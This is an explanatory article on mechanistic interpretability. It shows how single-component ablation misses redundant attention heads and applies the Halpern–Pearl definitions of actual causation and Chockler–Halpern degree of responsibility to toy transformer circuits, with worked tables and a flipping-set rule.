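# Overdetermination, redundancy and degree of responsibility for neural network components

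## Why removing one component at a time can miss causes

Mechanistic interpretability is machine learning research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its components. A component is any part that a researcher can change separately from the rest, such as an attention head, a neuron or a whole layer. In the field's most common experiment, which resembles a lesion study in neuroscience, a researcher disables one component, runs the network again and checks whether the output has changed. If it has, the researcher gives the component some of the credit, and if it hasn't, the researcher usually rules the component out as a cause. Ruling it out is risky because several components may do the same job. Research on actual causation, which asks what caused a particular outcome in a particular situation, has dealt with the same difficulty for decades. It has produced a measure of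 each redundant cause's share in an outcome, called the degree of responsibility.

Suppose a network completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Two attention heads, A and B, each output 1 when the prompt names the Colosseum. A later neuron, C, switches on if it receives a 1 from either head, and pushes the answer towards "Rome". If one head is removed, the other still switches C on, but if both are removed, the network no longer answers "Rome". Someone who removes one component at a time will find that C matters but conclude that A and B do nothing, even though the answer needs at least one of them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the same three-part circuit, an OR gate, to warn practitioners about this problem.

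### Heads, neurons and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, its embedding. A series of layers then processes these vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as reading from a running total, the residual stream, and adding its result back in. At any depth, the stream is the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added.

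Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. The attention part consists of several heads, which run in parallel and move information from one token's position to another's. The MLP part consists of neurons, each of which computes a single number, its activation, from the stream at one position. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes heads and neurons in the same way, as components that add vectors to the stream: a head adds its output multiplied by its own output matrix, and a neuron adds a fixed vector, its own row of the layer's output matrix, multiplied by its activation. Because these are separate terms in one sum, a researcher can change any one of them alone.

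After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logit difference here is the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for a wrong answer such as "Paris". A head can change this difference directly, through its own term in the sum, or indirectly, by altering what later components read and therefore what they write. *Successor Heads* (2023) separates these effects by experiment. To measure the direct effect, the researcher swaps the head's output only at the end, after all later components have run. To measure the total effect, the researcher swaps it in place and lets everything downstream recompute. Ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which can be close to zero even when the direct effect is large if a later component makes up for the loss.

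### Ablation and activation patching

Ablating a component means replacing its activation with a value meant to carry no relevant information, since later layers still need some value in its place. We write f(x, a) for the model's output on input x with the component's activation fixed at a. Li and Janson (2024) describe the usual options in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Zero ablation computes f(x, 0). Mean ablation computes f(x, m), where m is the component's average activation over a set of inputs. Resample ablation computes f(x, a′), where a′ is the component's activation on another input x′ drawn at random.

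Ablation methods differ in what they remove. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that zero ablation removes both a component's average output and its variation from input to input, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The replacement value can also do damage, because it may make the network treat the input as a different one or put the network into a state that never occurred in training. Li and Janson call this spoofing. They measured it in the small language model GPT-2 on indirect object identification, a standard task in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For each component, they searched for the constant replacement value that did the least damage. For the median component, this damage was 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation, 17.7% of that from resample ablation and 33.0% of that from mean ablation.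 So most of the damage these common methods measure comes from the replacement value rather than the loss of information. An ablation study can therefore overstate the importance of a minor component, and it can also miss an important component that is redundant.

A coding error can also make an ablation remove the wrong thing. GPT-2's attention layer joins the outputs of its heads and passes them through one shared matrix, which mixes them together. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports an existing implementation that zeroed a head-sized slice of the result after this mixing, which removed a little of every head's contribution rather than all of one head's. To remove a single head, the code has to zero its output before the matrix is applied.

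Activation patching uses a value from a deliberately chosen second input. Heimersheim and Nanda's procedure, with their own example, runs as follows:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
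4. Compare the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" with those from an untouched run.
5. Repeat for every component of interest.

Patching is a narrower test than ablation because it picks out only the components that carry the difference between the two prompts. A head that encodes only that the sentence is about a landmark will have much the same activation on both prompts, so patching it will have little effect. If the Colosseum prompt is the normal one, the steps above put activations from the other prompt into a normal run, which researchers call noising. Denoising puts activations from the normal run into the other one.

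### The forward pass as a causal model

To say that a head caused an answer, we need an account of causation, and the structural causal model suits networks unusually well. Chockler and Halpern explain in *Responsibility and Blame* that some variables in such a model get their values from outside it. An assignment of values to these variables is called a context. Each of the other variables gets its value from its own equation. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

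A forward pass, meaning one run of the network from input to logits, has this form. The input fixes the context, the activations are the variables and the layers supply the equations. Each layer depends only on earlier layers and the input, so there are no loops and every context has exactly one solution. Ablating head A replaces A's equation with a constant such as 0, and the rest of the network computes as before. Patching does the same with a constant taken from another run. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) develop this reading in *Causal Abstraction* and note that researchers can measure and set every variable in a network exactly, which they can't do with weather, brains or economies. Researchers can therefore find out what would have happened otherwise by running one more forward pass.

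The weights determine the equations, but the researcher chooses the variables and the outcome. The variables can be layers, attention heads or neurons of the same network. The outcome can be "the logit difference is 5" or "the model answers Rome", and these can have different causes even when both occur in the same run.

### The but-for test

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known modern statement of the counterfactual idea in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out a version in which an actual event e depends on another actual event c if e would not have occurred without c. Lawyers call this the but-for test and call an event that passes it a but-for cause.

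Single ablation applies the but-for test to a network. Let c be the event that head A has the activation it has, and e the event that the model answers "Rome". The researcher sets A to its ablated value, recomputes everything downstream and checks whether e still occurs. The ablated value defines what "without c" means, so the choice between zero, mean and resample ablation can change the result. In the invented network, A goes to 0, B and C stay at 1, and the model still answers "Rome". A is therefore not a but-for cause, and by the same reasoning neither is B.

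Lewis held that dependence between actual events is sufficient for causation but not necessary, so an event that fails the test can still be a cause. In Chockler and Halpern's election example, every vote for a candidate who wins 6–5 passes the test. If he wins 11–0, no vote passes, but it would be odd to infer that the votes didn't elect him.

### Overdetermination, preemption and additive contribution

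Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and each throw is accurate enough to break it. If both rocks hit at the same moment, this is overdetermination, in which several causes act at once and each is enough for the outcome. Suppose instead that Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle stood. This is preemption, in which one cause produces the outcome and thereby stops a second cause that would otherwise have produced it. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) bases its synthetic tests on these two patterns.

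In both versions the bottle breaks without Suzy's throw, so the but-for test fails her twice. What differs is the path in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes the second version with separate variables for throwing and hitting:

- Suzy's rock hits if Suzy throws.
- Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.
- The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

If Suzy doesn't throw, Billy's rock hits the bottle instead, and the bottle still shatters. A less detailed model with variables only for the throws and the shattering can't show whose rock hit the bottle, because the two throws play the same role in it.

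The same contrast can arise between two attention heads, A and B. In overdetermination, both heads promote "Rome" on an ordinary run. In preemption, only A does, and its activity prevents B from doing so until A is removed. GPT-2 has heads that behave roughly like B in the preemption case, known as backup heads.

Both kinds of redundancy differ from additive contribution, in which each component shifts the output by a measurable amount of its own. Suppose A adds 2 to the logit difference and B adds 3. Removing A lowers the difference by 2, removing B lowers it by 3, and removing both lowers it by 5, so testing one component at a time correctly measures each contribution.

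The table gives the logit difference in invented two-head networks for each case. All of them start from 5.

| Case | Head B on an untouched run | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | active | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Preemption, B takes over fully | silent | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Preemption, B makes up 70% of the loss | silent | 3.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Additive contribution | active | 3 | 2 | 0 |

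The first two rows have identical ablation results. Removing both components shows that the pair matters, but distinguishing overdetermination from full preemption requires examining B's activity in the intact network. The third row bears on Mueller's (2024) remark in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that single ablation finds the preempting component and misses only its backup. This is true if the backup compensates for only part of the lost effect, but if it compensates for all of it, single ablation misses both components. Even partial compensation can distort a ranking of components. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) scored the heads that normally supply the name in GPT-2's indirect-object task at 0.14 and their backups at 0.74 when they ignored interactions between the two groups.

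In the additive row, whether the two heads are redundant depends on the outcome being measured. Removing either head reduces the logit difference, so both contribute to its size. But "Rome" still outscores "Paris" after either removal, by 3 without A and by 2 without B. Only removing both heads brings the difference down to 0, a tie. The heads therefore overdetermine the fact that "Rome" outscores "Paris". The 11–0 election has the same structure, since each vote adds one to the margin and none decides the result. So a claim that two components are redundant is incomplete unless the outcome is specified.

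A null result from a single ablation is ambiguous because the component may be either redundant or idle. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that removing the output of a single unit that tracks the difference between function words and content words changed the model's next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a unit of information). The paper interprets this as redundancy, on the view that training spreads each feature over many units. The tiny effect alone could not support that interpretation. Removing a whole block of units did more damage than the single removals added together, which is better evidence of redundancy.

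The obvious remedy is to test components in groups, but the computation required grows quickly. A complete account of n components requires intervening on every subset, which *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes takes 2ⁿ forward passes. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads. Testing all 10,296 pairs is manageable, but there are about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets.

Even complete results would leave open how much credit A and B each deserve. "Responsibility", in Chockler and Halpern's sense, is a component's share in causing an outcome, determined by how much else would have to change before the outcome depended on that component alone. Their definition applies to attention heads as well as voters because it deliberately leaves out intentions and the alternatives open to an agent, both of which a moral judgement would need.

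## The Halpern–Pearl definition of cause, applied to a forward pass

Removing one of two redundant heads doesn't change the output because the other head is enough to produce it. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causation handles this case by applying the but-for test under a contingency, a hypothetical setting of other variables. Roughly, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if the outcome depends on it under some acceptable contingency. On this definition, head A was a cause of the answer "Rome" because the answer would have depended on A if head B had been off.

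Specifying which contingencies are acceptable has proved hard, and the definition now has three versions. The first appeared in a 2001 conference paper, available online as Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2013). The 2005 journal version tightened one of its conditions. Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) replaced that condition with a simpler restriction. Halpern calls the three versions the original, updated and modified definitions.

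### The conditions

A verdict is always relative to a causal model and a context, which for a neural network means one set of weights and one prompt. The candidate cause is X = x, where X is one or more components and x is their actual activations. The outcome is φ, for example "the model answers Rome". The expression [X ← x′] φ means that φ would hold if someone set X to x′ and let everything downstream recompute, and ¬φ means that φ does not hold. X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets these conditions:

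- **AC1:** X = x and φ are both true in the actual run.
- **AC2:** φ depends on X under an acceptable contingency.
- **AC3:** X is minimal, so no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes irrelevant parts from a cause. Halpern and Pearl point out that without it, lighting a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire. Similarly, in a network, an important head together with any idle head would count as a cause.

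The versions differ only in AC2. In the original, the researcher divides the model's variables into two groups. Z contains X and whatever carries its influence to the outcome, and W contains everything else. AC2 holds if there are values x′ for X and w′ for W such that:

- **AC2(a):** [X ← x′, W ← w′] ¬φ
- **AC2(b):** [X ← x, W ← w′, Z′ ← z\*] φ for every subset Z′ of Z, where z\* stands for actual values

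Part (a) is the but-for test with W set to w′. Part (b) rules out contingencies that would change the outcome by themselves. If X keeps its actual value, the outcome must still occur when W is set to w′, even if some members of Z return to their actual values.

The updated version keeps part (a) but requires in part (b) that φ also hold when only some of W changes. The formula becomes [X ← x, W′ ← w′, Z′ ← z\*] φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z. The modified version has a single requirement, [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, where w is the actual value of W. The researcher may hold other variables at their actual values but may not set them to anything else. Part (b) is then unnecessary, because setting X and W to their actual values changes nothing, so φ still holds.

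A witness is the combination of W, its values and x′ that makes AC2 true. It is the evidence for a causal claim, since anyone can rerun the network with those settings and check the result. The degree of responsibility also depends on the number of changes in the witness.

Halpern calls part (a) a necessity condition and part (b) a sufficiency condition. Interpretability researchers also use these terms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats ablation as the test of necessity and denoising as the test of sufficiency. The main difference is that Halpern and Pearl's conditions allow other components to be in an unusual state.

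If ablating a single component changes the outcome, that component is a cause under every version of the definition, because W can be empty. The versions disagree only about components whose ablation alone leaves the outcome unchanged.

### Two heads that each suffice

The two networks below are invented, and the verdicts come from applying the definitions by hand. The first is the earlier OR gate. In it, x = 1 if the prompt names the Colosseum, heads A1 and A2 both copy x, and y = A1 OR A2, where y = 1 means "Rome". On the Colosseum prompt, all four variables are 1.

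Under the original definition, the test of A1 runs as follows:

1. A1 = 1 and y = 1 in the actual run, so AC1 holds.
2. Let W be A2, and set it to 0. If A1 is also 0, then y = 0, so AC2(a) holds.
3. If A2 is 0 but A1 is still 1, then y = 1, so AC2(b) holds.
4. A1 is a single component with no smaller part, so AC3 holds.

A1 is therefore a cause, and by symmetry so is A2. The updated definition gives the same result. Halpern and Pearl likewise count each match as a cause when two arsonists each drop one in a dry forest and either match alone would have burned it down.

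The modified definition doesn't allow step 2, because A2 was actually 1. With A2 frozen at 1, y stays at 1 whatever happens to A1, so A1 is not a cause, and neither is A2. But setting both heads to 0 makes y = 0, while setting only one does not, so the pair is the cause. Halpern calls each member "part of a cause". In this network the pair is also the minimal flipping set, the smallest set of components whose joint removal changes the outcome.

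The argument for the modified verdict compares this network with one where y = A1 AND A2. In that network, removing either head changes the answer, so each head is a cause by itself under every version. The original definition therefore gives the same verdicts for OR and AND, although the two circuits respond very differently to damage, while the modified definition distinguishes them. Halpern counts this in favour of the modified definition, but he allows that calling each match a cause outright is arguably an advantage of the older versions. The choice of definition matters less because he also proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both earlier ones. A researcher who wants a list of the components involved can read "part of a cause" as "cause".

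Some interpretability work already uses contingencies of the older kind. To find the heads responsible for a retrieval task, *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) selects one head, suppresses it, and scores the remaining heads while it stays suppressed. The procedure repeats until a new head adds less than 5% of the first head's effect or ten heads have been selected. This procedure can credit a head that independent screening misses because of redundancy. In Halpern and Pearl's terms, this is AC2(a) with W set to non-actual values. AC2(b) would add a check that the model still gets the answer right with the earlier heads suppressed and the candidate intact. If suppressing the earlier heads has already destroyed the answer, a further drop in performance doesn't show that the candidate caused the answer.

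### A primary head and a dormant backup

In the second network, a primary head P copies x. A backup head B switches on only if the prompt names the Colosseum and P is off, so B = x AND NOT P. The output is y = P OR B. GPT-2's backup heads show this preemption pattern.

| Intervention on the Colosseum prompt | P | B | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove P | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove P and freeze B at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
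| Switch B on | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing P alone leaves y at 1. But B was actually 0, so even the modified definition allows the researcher to hold B at 0, and then y depends on P. P = 1 is therefore a cause under all three versions, with B = 0 as the witness. B = 0 is not itself a cause, since switching B on can never turn y from 1 to 0.

Researchers already freeze components this way when they measure a head's direct effect. W is then everything downstream of the head, whereas in ordinary ablation W is empty. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) gives the same reason for freezing variables, which is to stop them from masking or compensating for the change. The paper computes causes under the modified definition for real neural networks, but its candidate causes are input features, not internal components.

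A direct-effect measurement tests only one of the contingencies that the modified definition allows. Suppose P acts through a later head Q, so that Q = P, B = x AND NOT Q, and y = Q OR B. Freezing everything after P holds Q at 1, so P's direct effect is zero. Freezing only B lets Q fall to 0 when P is set to 0, and y falls with it, so P is a cause. A direct effect large enough to change the answer shows that a head is a cause, but a small one doesn't rule it out.

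The backup path also shows why the older definitions need AC2(b). Suppose the backup has an earlier stage R that copies x, so that B = R AND NOT P. On the Colosseum prompt R is 1, but P prevents it from having any effect, as with Billy's throw in the rock-throwing case. If P were off, y would depend on R, so AC2(a) holds. But AC2(b) fails, because y becomes 0 if we keep R at 1, set P to 0 and return B to its actual value of 0. R is therefore not a cause. The argument is shorter under the modified definition, because P must stay at 1, where R makes no difference to y.

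Part (b) is easy to leave out by mistake. *A11 — Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)*, a web page that restates the definition for model components, includes only part (a) of AC2. Taken literally, this version would make R a cause of the answer. The page also describes a program to find actual causes, but nobody has written it. The page's argument for such a program is sound. A head with an average patching score of 0.5 over 100 prompts might contribute moderately to every answer, or it might decide half the answers and be irrelevant to the rest. Actual causation distinguishes these cases because it applies to one prompt at a time.

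### Why the definition changed twice

Hopkins and Pearl found the counterexample that led to the updated definition. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. In the actual case, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C loads and shoots his own. A's loading shouldn't count as a cause of death, but it does under the original definition, because if B had shot and C had not, the prisoner would have died if A loaded the gun and survived if A didn't.

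A network has the same structure if y = (A AND B) OR C, where head A writes information that only B can use, B is inactive on this prompt, and C produces the answer by itself. The original definition counts A as a cause even though nothing used its information, because y depends on A when B is switched on and C is switched off. The updated definition avoids this by also testing parts of that contingency. If only C is switched off and B stays inactive, y is 0 even with A active, so the contingency fails the stricter AC2(b).

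Under the original definition, every cause is a single event, which simplifies the search. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) showed that under the updated definition, a cause can consist of several events. In its example, a candidate wins if Alice votes for her or if two scanners both register Bob's vote. If Alice votes against the candidate, she also sets both scanners to 0. When Alice and Bob both vote for the candidate, the two scanner readings together are a cause of her victory, but neither reading is a cause alone. A search for causes therefore has to consider sets of components as well as single ones.

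Other counterexamples still applied to the updated definition. In one by Weslake, a lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and it lights if at least two switches match. Switch A is at 1, and B and C are both at −1. A seems irrelevant, because B and C match each other. But if B had been at 1, the lamp would have depended on A, so both older definitions count A as a cause. The modified definition rules this out because B was not at 1. This kind of case is a danger for interpretability, because researchers who may set the rest of a network to any values can often find a setting in which an idle component matters.

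### How finely to divide the network

Halpern (2014) acknowledges in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that an event can be a cause in one model but not in a closely related one, and that the definition doesn't determine which model is better. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) repeats an earlier remark that building a good model is "more of an art than a science". *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) concludes that applications will need far more work on choosing variables.

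Halpern's 2015 paper includes an example that carries over directly to neural networks. In this version of the earlier network, where either A1 or A2 is enough, three neurons lie between the heads and the output. N1 switches on if only A1 is active, N2 if only A2 is active, and N3 if both are. The output y is 1 if any of these neurons is on, so it is still the same function of the two heads. But N2 is 0 in the actual forward pass, so the modified definition allows holding it at 0. If A1 is then removed, N3 switches off, N2 stays off, and y becomes 0, which makes A1 a cause rather than just part of one.

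Now keep only N2, so that y = A1 OR N2. This is the backup circuit again, with A1 as the primary head and A2 as the early stage of the backup. All three designs compute A1 OR A2, yet the modified definition gives three different results:

| Neurons between the heads and the output | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Part of a cause | Part of a cause |
| N1, N2 and N3 | Cause | Cause |
| N2 only | Cause | Not a cause |

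Halpern sees this as an advantage. He argues that a modeller who includes the mechanism presumably cares how the outcome came about, and without A1 it would have come about differently. The argument is stronger for a neural network than for a story about a fire, because a storyteller can add variables at will, while a network's weights determine whether it contains something like N2. A researcher who treats the whole layer as one component will miss N2. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 paper gives the general rule that a model can show that one candidate preempted another only if it includes a variable whose value depends on which of them produced the outcome.

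Dividing a causal model into more variables can also produce causes that seem wrong. In an example from Hall, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down one of two tracks, which meet again further on. The flip isn't a cause of the train's arrival if one variable records which track the train takes, but it is if each track has its own variable. The researcher can then hold the unused track at "no train", so that the train arrives only if the engineer flips the switch. Halpern and Pearl accept this result because separate variables represent tracks that can fail separately. Attention heads can also fail separately, so a head that only determines which of two later heads delivers an answer will count as a cause of that answer, even if the answer would have arrived anyway.

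### Which value counts as off, and what counts as the outcome

AC2 requires only that *some* replacement value changes the outcome. If mean ablation of a head doesn't change the answer, the head may still be a cause, because zero ablation or a value from another prompt might change the answer. The researcher chooses which values a component can take when defining the causal model.

That choice interacts with the threshold that turns a continuous output into an event. In Halpern's example, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and another dumps 60. The fish die if the total reaches some threshold. In a network version with the same ratio, head A adds 5 to the logit difference, head B adds 3, and the event occurs if the difference is at least k.

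| k | Original and updated definitions | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A and B are each causes | A and B are each causes |
| 4 | A is a cause, and B is too if A's contribution can be at least 1 but below 4 | Only A is a cause |
| 2.5 | A and B are each causes | Only the pair is a cause |

In the middle row, whether B is a cause depends on the ablation method. Under zero ablation, A contributes either 5 or 0. The total is above 4 in the first case and below 4 in the second, whatever B does, so B is not a cause. Resample ablation might set A's contribution to 2. The total would then be 5 with B and 2 without it, so B would be a cause. Partial ablation, which scales an activation down, could have the same effect. The modified definition avoids this problem for B because A has to keep its actual contribution of 5.

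Extra values can even make a head that counts against an outcome one of its causes. Suppose 17 heads each add one point to "Rome" and two heads each add one point to "Paris". If no head can favour anything else, the "Paris" heads are not causes of the answer "Rome". If heads can also favour "London", there is a contingency in which eight of the "Rome" heads do so. "Rome" then leads "London" by 9 to 8, and if one "Paris" head also switched to "London", those two answers would tie. This makes that head's support for "Paris" a cause of the answer "Rome" under the older definitions. Livengood raised this objection using voters and a third candidate, and the modified definition avoids it.

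Stating the alternatives removes much of the ambiguity. Halpern and Pearl allow contrastive claims, in which X = x rather than X = x′ caused φ rather than φ′. To contrast outcomes, they replace ¬φ in AC2(a) with the specific alternative φ′. Activation patching results fit this form well. A typical result is that a head's activation on the Colosseum prompt, rather than its activation on the Louvre prompt, caused the model to rank "Rome" above "Paris" rather than below it.

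Strobel and colleagues define the event by an acceptance set, the range of outputs that count as the same outcome, and call this "a modeling choice". In their running example, a network gives a loan applicant a default risk of 0.66, and the acceptance set is every score of at least 0.5, which counts as high risk. In their experiments, the set is an interval around the actual output. A component whose removal only raises the score can be a but-for cause under the interval, because a large enough increase leaves the set, but not under the threshold. Whichever event they choose, researchers should expect to find more than one minimal cause in many cases, as Strobel and colleagues did in 68.7% of their test instances.

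### Settings that never occur on real inputs

A far-fetched contingency can make the definition count an event as a cause when it isn't one. Halpern and Pearl imagine that a factory machine severs Fred's finger, surgeons reattach it, and a month later it works normally. The accident didn't cause the finger to work. Now add a loan shark who might have been waiting outside to cut off the same finger and throw it away. Under the contingency that he was waiting, the accident saved the finger by sending Fred to hospital, so it becomes a cause of the finger's working. Their 2005 paper adds a set of allowable settings to the model and restricts AC2 to those settings. If the loan shark is purely fanciful, the modeller excludes the settings in which he is waiting.

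Unrealistic combinations also distort results in practice. In Strobel and colleagues' case study of a US food assistance programme, ignoring the dependencies between input features more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9% of the causes reported this way were spurious under the study's causal model.

Ablation and patching often put a network into states that no input produces. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) formally separates these from ordinary states by taking the set of hidden states that interventions can produce and removing those that inputs produce. A natural rule for a neural network would be to allow only combinations of activations that occur on some real input.

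This rule solves a problem that affects all three definitions. In another of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The man survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, he dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of his survival, even though it only neutralised a danger that the bodyguard created by adding it.

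A head P could do the same if it promotes "Rome" but also triggers a later head S, which would suppress "Rome" if P weren't promoting it. Then S = P and y = P OR NOT S. Removing P doesn't change y, because S switches off too. Freezing S at 1 and removing P makes y = 0. A primary head with a backup gives the same results, with no effect from ordinary ablation and a large effect when later components are frozen. The rule about real inputs distinguishes the two circuits. In the backup network, P and B are both 0 whenever the prompt doesn't name the Colosseum, so the frozen setting is allowable. In the other network, S is never active without P, so the frozen setting is not allowable and P is no longer a cause.

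Halpern came to think that a fixed set of allowable settings was not enough, because a contingency can be reasonable in one context and far-fetched in another. If a hospital has 100 doctors and only one is assigned to Billy, that doctor's failure to treat him caused his illness to continue, and the other 99 doctors' failures did not. But any of the 99 might have been the assigned doctor, so treatment by any of them can't be ruled out in advance.

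The equations alone don't determine what counts as a cause either. Suppose a bodyguard adds an antidote to coffee that nobody has poisoned. The drinker survives if there is no poison OR there is an antidote. This equation has the same form as the one for the two matches, but most people would deny that the antidote caused his survival. Halpern therefore ranks possible worlds by how surprising they are and restricts AC2(a) to worlds no more surprising than the actual one. For a network, an obvious choice would be to rank combinations of activations by how often they occur on real text.

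### Two components that always agree

Restricting the settings to those that real inputs produce works badly for perfectly redundant components. In the network where either A1 or A2 is enough, both heads copy x, so on every prompt they are either both on or both off. A researcher can still test whether the answer disappears when both are off, but can't test AC2(b), which requires A1 on and A2 off. Within the allowable settings, this network looks the same as one where y = A1 and A2 is a copy that doesn't affect y.

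A post titled *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* uses this difficulty to object to causal abstraction. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, explains the standard test. A simple causal model is an abstraction of a language model if swapping in values from another input has matching effects on both. In the puzzle, two variables are equal on every input under consideration, but only one of them drives the output. A simple model in which the wrong variable drives the output still passes the test, though it would make false predictions on inputs where the two variables differed.

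One reader replied that the explanation should include the condition it relies on, x1 = x2. The post's author agreed that this would correct the predictions, but not the description of the mechanism. Another reader argued that causal models always need assumptions about their inputs, because for any finite set of tested inputs, someone could build a network that fits the explanation on all of them but fails to fit it on another. The author accepted this too, but maintained that the explanation misdescribes the computation even on the original inputs.

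Inputs on which A1 and A2 differ would distinguish the redundant network from the one with the unread copy. If no such inputs exist, the researcher can drop the restriction and set each component separately. With A1 on and A2 off, y is 1 in both networks. When the settings are swapped, y is still 1 in the redundant network but 0 in the other, which shows that A2 is the unread copy there. However, no prompt produces this combination of activations, so an unexpected result could come from the unusual state rather than the circuit's normal operation. Unless the researcher can tell from the weights what later components read, a run of this kind is needed to support a claim that two perfectly correlated heads are redundant.

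## Degree of responsibility and how to compute it for redundant components

The Halpern–Pearl definition only classifies something as a cause or not a cause. Under its original version, if several attention heads could each produce "Rome" alone, every one of them is a cause. This holds for two heads or a hundred, although each head matters much less when there are a hundred. Chockler and Halpern introduced the degree of responsibility to capture this difference. It is 0 for anything that isn't a cause and 1/(k+1) for a cause, where k is the smallest number of other variables that have to change before the outcome depends on that cause.

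In the notation of AC2, k is the number of variables in W whose values in the contingency differ from their actual values. Variables held at their actual values don't add to k. A but-for cause needs no changes, so k is 0 and its responsibility is 1.

In Chockler and Halpern's election, each vote for a candidate who wins 6–5 is critical, because changing it alone would change the result. Each of his voters therefore has responsibility 1. If he wins 11–0, five others have to switch sides before any remaining vote for him becomes critical, so k is 5 and each voter has responsibility 1/6. If he wins 1001–0, each voter has responsibility 1/501. People who voted for the loser have responsibility 0 for the victory.

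### Equal components

We invented the network examples below and calculated their values by hand from the published definitions. Suppose n heads are active and the model answers "Rome" as long as at least t of them stay active. To make one head critical, we have to switch off n − t of the others, which leaves exactly t active, so each head has responsibility 1/(n − t + 1). The 11–0 election is the case n = 11 and t = 6.

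| Active heads (n) | Heads needed (t) | Responsibility of each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 6 | 1/6 |
| 100 | 1 | 1/100 |
| 100 | 98 | 1/3 |

Degree of responsibility depends only on the surplus n − t, so a head in a group of 100 where 98 are needed has the same responsibility as one of three heads that are each enough. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge a similar oddity in elections. The only voter in a 1–0 result and each winning voter in a 100–99 result all have responsibility 1, although a winning voter in the 100–99 case could fairly say that many others voted the same way. They add that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

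A voter who switches sides in the election takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, whereas a head set to zero is more like a voter who stays at home. Suppose 11 heads each add 1 to the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris". Under zero ablation, the researcher must ablate ten heads before the last one is critical, so each has responsibility 1/11. If the researcher instead patches in activations from a prompt about the Louvre, and each patched head then contributes −1, patching five heads is enough to make any remaining head critical, so each has responsibility 1/6. A responsibility value therefore means little unless the researcher states the replacement value.

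Responsibility also depends on how components are grouped. Chockler and Halpern merge ten of the 11 voters into one variable that records all ten votes. A single change to this variable can switch five votes, so the remaining voter's responsibility rises from 1/6 to 1/2. Similarly, ten of the heads in a network could be treated as one layer. If six active heads are needed and the layer can only be fully on or fully off, the eleventh head's responsibility is 0, because the network loses the answer when the layer is off, whatever that head does.

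### The flipping-set rule

Components usually differ in strength, so the formula for equal heads doesn't apply. A more general rule uses minimal flipping sets. It works under three conditions:

- Every component under study is active in the intact run.
- No component under study changes the activation of another.
- Removals can only weaken the outcome, so adding components to a flipping set always gives another flipping set.

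Under these conditions, a component's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal flipping set that contains it. Let F be that set for head X. Removing every member of F except X leaves the answer unchanged, because F is minimal. Removing X as well then changes the answer, so |F| − 1 changes are enough to make X critical.

Removing fewer than |F| − 1 other components can't make X critical. Suppose removing a smaller set W did. Then W and X together would be a flipping set, and some minimal flipping set would lie inside it. That minimal set would include X, because otherwise removing W alone would already have destroyed the answer. But it would also be smaller than F, which contradicts the choice of F. So k is |F| − 1, and the responsibility is 1/|F|.

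Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman, in *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, give a circuit that makes a good test. In network terms, there are four active heads, and the answer occurs if A and B are on, or A and C, or B and C, or A and D. No single removal changes the answer. The minimal flipping sets are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C, D}. A, B and C therefore each have responsibility 1/2, while D has 1/3. (The paper prints 1/3 for A, but its own definition gives 1/2, since removing B is enough to make A critical.)

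Requiring flipping sets to be minimal excludes idle components, as AC3 does. For example, an idle fifth head E belongs to the flipping set {A, B, E} but to no minimal flipping set, so its responsibility is 0.

The rule also gives a search procedure. The researcher removes components one at a time, then in pairs, then in threes, and skips any group that contains a flipping set already found. A component that first appears in a flipping set of size s has responsibility 1/s. If the search needs too much compute and stops after size s, any component that hasn't appeared in a flipping set has a responsibility of at most 1/(s+1).

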